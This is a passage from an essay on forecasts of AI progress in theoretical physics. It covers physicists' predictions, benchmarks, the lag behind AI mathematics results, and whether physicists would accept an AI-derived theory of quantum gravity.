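The models had advanced by one year of graduate school in four months. At that rate, they would advance three more years by December 2026 and four by April 2027. But this extrapolation rests on two data points, both one physicist's impressions, and it assumes that every year is equally hard for a model, although the open-ended work starts only in the third year.

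With three months to go, the forecast seems to underestimate AI's ability to calculate and overestimate its ability to do the rest. Astra can do calculations that would take an expert a day, which most new PhDs couldn't do outside their own specialty. But the best agent passes only about a quarter of its attempts at FrontierPhysics, whose tasks are closer to doctoral research projects.

Schwartz also wrote that he expected "the floodgates" to open very soon, and submissions to hep-th rose sharply within about two months. He was less accurate in predicting that physicists would use AI to work on harder problems and would choose "quality, not quantity". His own BootLoops project produced 36 manuscripts, about one every two and a half days. Specialists had been unable to solve some of those problems for years, so producing many papers doesn't always rule out working on hard problems.

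Other physicists underestimated the models. Chang reports that Raju and his colleague at Google DeepMind began TheoPhysEval expecting most of the problems to be too hard for the models. Von Hippel recalls on 4 gravitons that at a June conference in honour of Dixon, the physicist Anastasia Volovich called the nine-loop calculation a benchmark for measuring any "AI takeover"; Claude completed the calculation before September.

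Both of these surprises concerned problems with a definite answer. Nobody has reported a similar leap in models' judgement of which problems are interesting. In March, Schwartz wrote that models "have no clue what an interesting problem is yet", and in October Chandra and colleagues still complained that agents proposed dull problems. Both are impressions, so some progress may have gone unnoticed.

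Schwartz's longer forecasts have changed a good deal. At the meeting in Denver that Chua reported on 20 March, he predicted that language models would surpass human intelligence in five years. His essay, published three days later, predicted that AI would outperform people in every domain in about ten years. By October he expected its physics to be beyond human understanding in less than two years. These events differ slightly, but they are similar enough that the dates should be treated as rough. In Denver he based his prediction on the size of the models, which he said was growing about tenfold a year. At that rate they would be 100,000 times larger in five years, but nobody knows how large a model has to be to have good taste.

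In Denver, Ginsberg and Schwartz disagreed about whether AI could advance physics. But Ginsberg also said that AI might learn to ask good questions within the next decade, so their disagreement was partly about timing.

### What the comparison with mathematics assumes

The dates implied by a lag of six to 12 months depend on which mathematical result starts the count. OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. If the lag starts then, a comparable result in physics would come between March and September 2027. If it starts on 20 November, when Anthropic's mathematician announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the result would come between May and November. Aaronson gave his acquaintances' estimate before that proof was public, so they can't have been counting from it.

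It is also unclear what a comparable result in physics would be. Anyone who counts the Yang–Mills proof as a major physics result could say that physics was only a month behind, but many physicists don't count it as one.

The comparison with mathematics assumes that physicists can supply problems in the same form. Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, calls the mathematical results a real achievement, but points out that people gave the models both the problems and the history of earlier attempts. Physicists can give models both when they need a calculation done, but for quantum gravity they can supply only the history of earlier attempts.

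Von Hippel thinks AI could still make some progress here through mathematics, because many disputes about quantum gravity concern what the theories imply. Supporters of loop quantum gravity believe that their theory can describe a world like ours, while critics think that it makes space and time unrecognisable. If somebody stated the theory as a precise set of axioms, an AI system might prove one side right. A proof that the critics were right would rule out the theory without any experiment. Von Hippel's first test for AI is to prove the mass gap, the unsolved half of the Yang–Mills problem. If AI can't do that, he says, it probably can't do much else of this kind.

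The comparison also assumes that somebody will pay for the work. Von Hippel describes AI companies' work on mathematics and physics as a mixture of publicity, testing and employees' spare-time projects. A famous prize problem with a clear solution suits all three, but a long effort to find axioms for loop quantum gravity might suit none, so physics could fall further behind even if the models were capable of the work.

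If the estimate is right, a clear sign of it should appear by the end of 2027. The absence of one would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that the models weren't good enough or that nobody had tried.

### An answer in exchange for human physics

Several of the physicists also considered whether they would accept the answer to quantum gravity from AI if it meant the end of physics done by people. Huxiu summarises three replies. Schwartz joked that this would be selling one's soul to the devil, then said that he would do it and that people would just have to be a little humbler. Maldacena doesn't think it matters who creates knowledge as long as people can still understand it. Harlow would refuse, and said that he probably wouldn't even look at the result, but would find a bar and play the piano.

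In their replies, Schwartz emphasized knowing the answer, Maldacena understanding it, and Harlow doing the work. But Harlow also said that the old way of doing physics and mathematics was probably over, or soon would be, and that he wasn't sad about it. He may have done 95 percent of a project before he can calculate anything, so he could give up the calculations and keep most of what he values.

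The replies are easier to compare if we assume the theory is correct but no person can follow it. People could still learn a great deal by using such a theory to answer questions. Babylonian astronomers could predict lunar eclipses without a geometrical model of the Sun, Earth and Moon, because they knew that eclipses tend to repeat after 223 lunar months, a little over 18 years. Someone who mainly wants predictions could be content with a theory of quantum gravity like this. Schwartz seems prepared for one, since he suggested in Denver that people may never understand a theory of everything, just as cats will never understand chess.

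By Maldacena's condition, this would be a bad trade. But his condition doesn't specify how many people have to understand the theory. If a dozen specialists could follow it after ten years of study with an AI tutor, he might well be satisfied, although nearly everyone else would have to trust them. Unlike Harlow's answer, his also depends on the forecasts. If Schwartz is right about 2028, the kind of knowledge Maldacena would welcome may soon be hard to get.

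Understanding has a practical use here too. The hypothetical theory is assumed to be correct, but physicists given a real one would have to decide whether to believe it. Von Hippel calls quantum gravity "a question of which bullets you're willing to bite", meaning which unwelcome consequences you will accept. He thinks that if AI settles the matter, it will be by being extraordinarily persuasive. People who couldn't follow the argument would have little protection against a persuasive theory that was wrong. This seems to me a good reason to prefer Maldacena's condition to Schwartz's unconditional yes, even for someone who cares only about the answer.

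The trade also changes when a discovery has practical benefits. Quantum gravity probably has none for now, because its effects matter only at enormous energies. If Harlow refused the answer, hardly anyone outside physics would be worse off. Refusing a cheap material that carried electricity without resistance at room temperature would be much harder to justify. Such a material could help save some of the roughly 5 percent of electricity that US power grids lose on the way to customers, and few people would insist on understanding it before using it. In 1986, physicists discovered a family of superconductors that work at unusually high temperatures, and engineers built powerful magnets from them while theorists were still arguing about why they work.

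Raju's example was dark matter, the unseen material that makes up about five-sixths of the matter in the universe. He said that if somebody told us what it was, we could only welcome the news, and could hardly complain that we hadn't wanted to know so soon. This isn't quite an answer to the same question, because he didn't attach a price. An answer about dark matter might even create work for people. Suppose an AI system concluded that it consists of axions with a mass of 10 millionths of an electronvolt. In a strong magnetic field, these should turn into radio waves with a frequency of

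f = mc²/h ≈ 2.4 GHz

where h is Planck's constant. Experimenters have to search for axions one narrow band of frequencies at a time, so they could tune a detector to this one and find out fairly quickly whether the prediction was right. Anyone could understand the answer, and people would have confirmed it.

Schwartz expects experiments to depend on human labour for the foreseeable future, because robots are still bad at tasks like tightening a bolt by feel inside a cramped vacuum chamber. If so, the trade would end only theorists' jobs, and people could still do theory for pleasure, just as chess players still compete decades after computers overtook them. In his essay, he imagines the subject becoming like music theory or French literature, a discipline for people who enjoy thinking in a certain way.

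For some physicists that would not be enough, because researchers usually want to find something that nobody knew. The astrophysicist Janna Levin told the New York Times that she feels an urgent need to finish her current work before AI does, so that people will know she did it first. She says little about the work in public, in case somebody gives the idea to a model. By contrast, Michael Brenner of Harvard, who also leads research at Google, wishes he were starting graduate school now.

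Physicists probably won't face this trade as a single choice. Harlow can't stop a colleague or a company from running the agents that produce a theory, even if he declines to read it. Physicists have more control over whether they keep training people to do the work.
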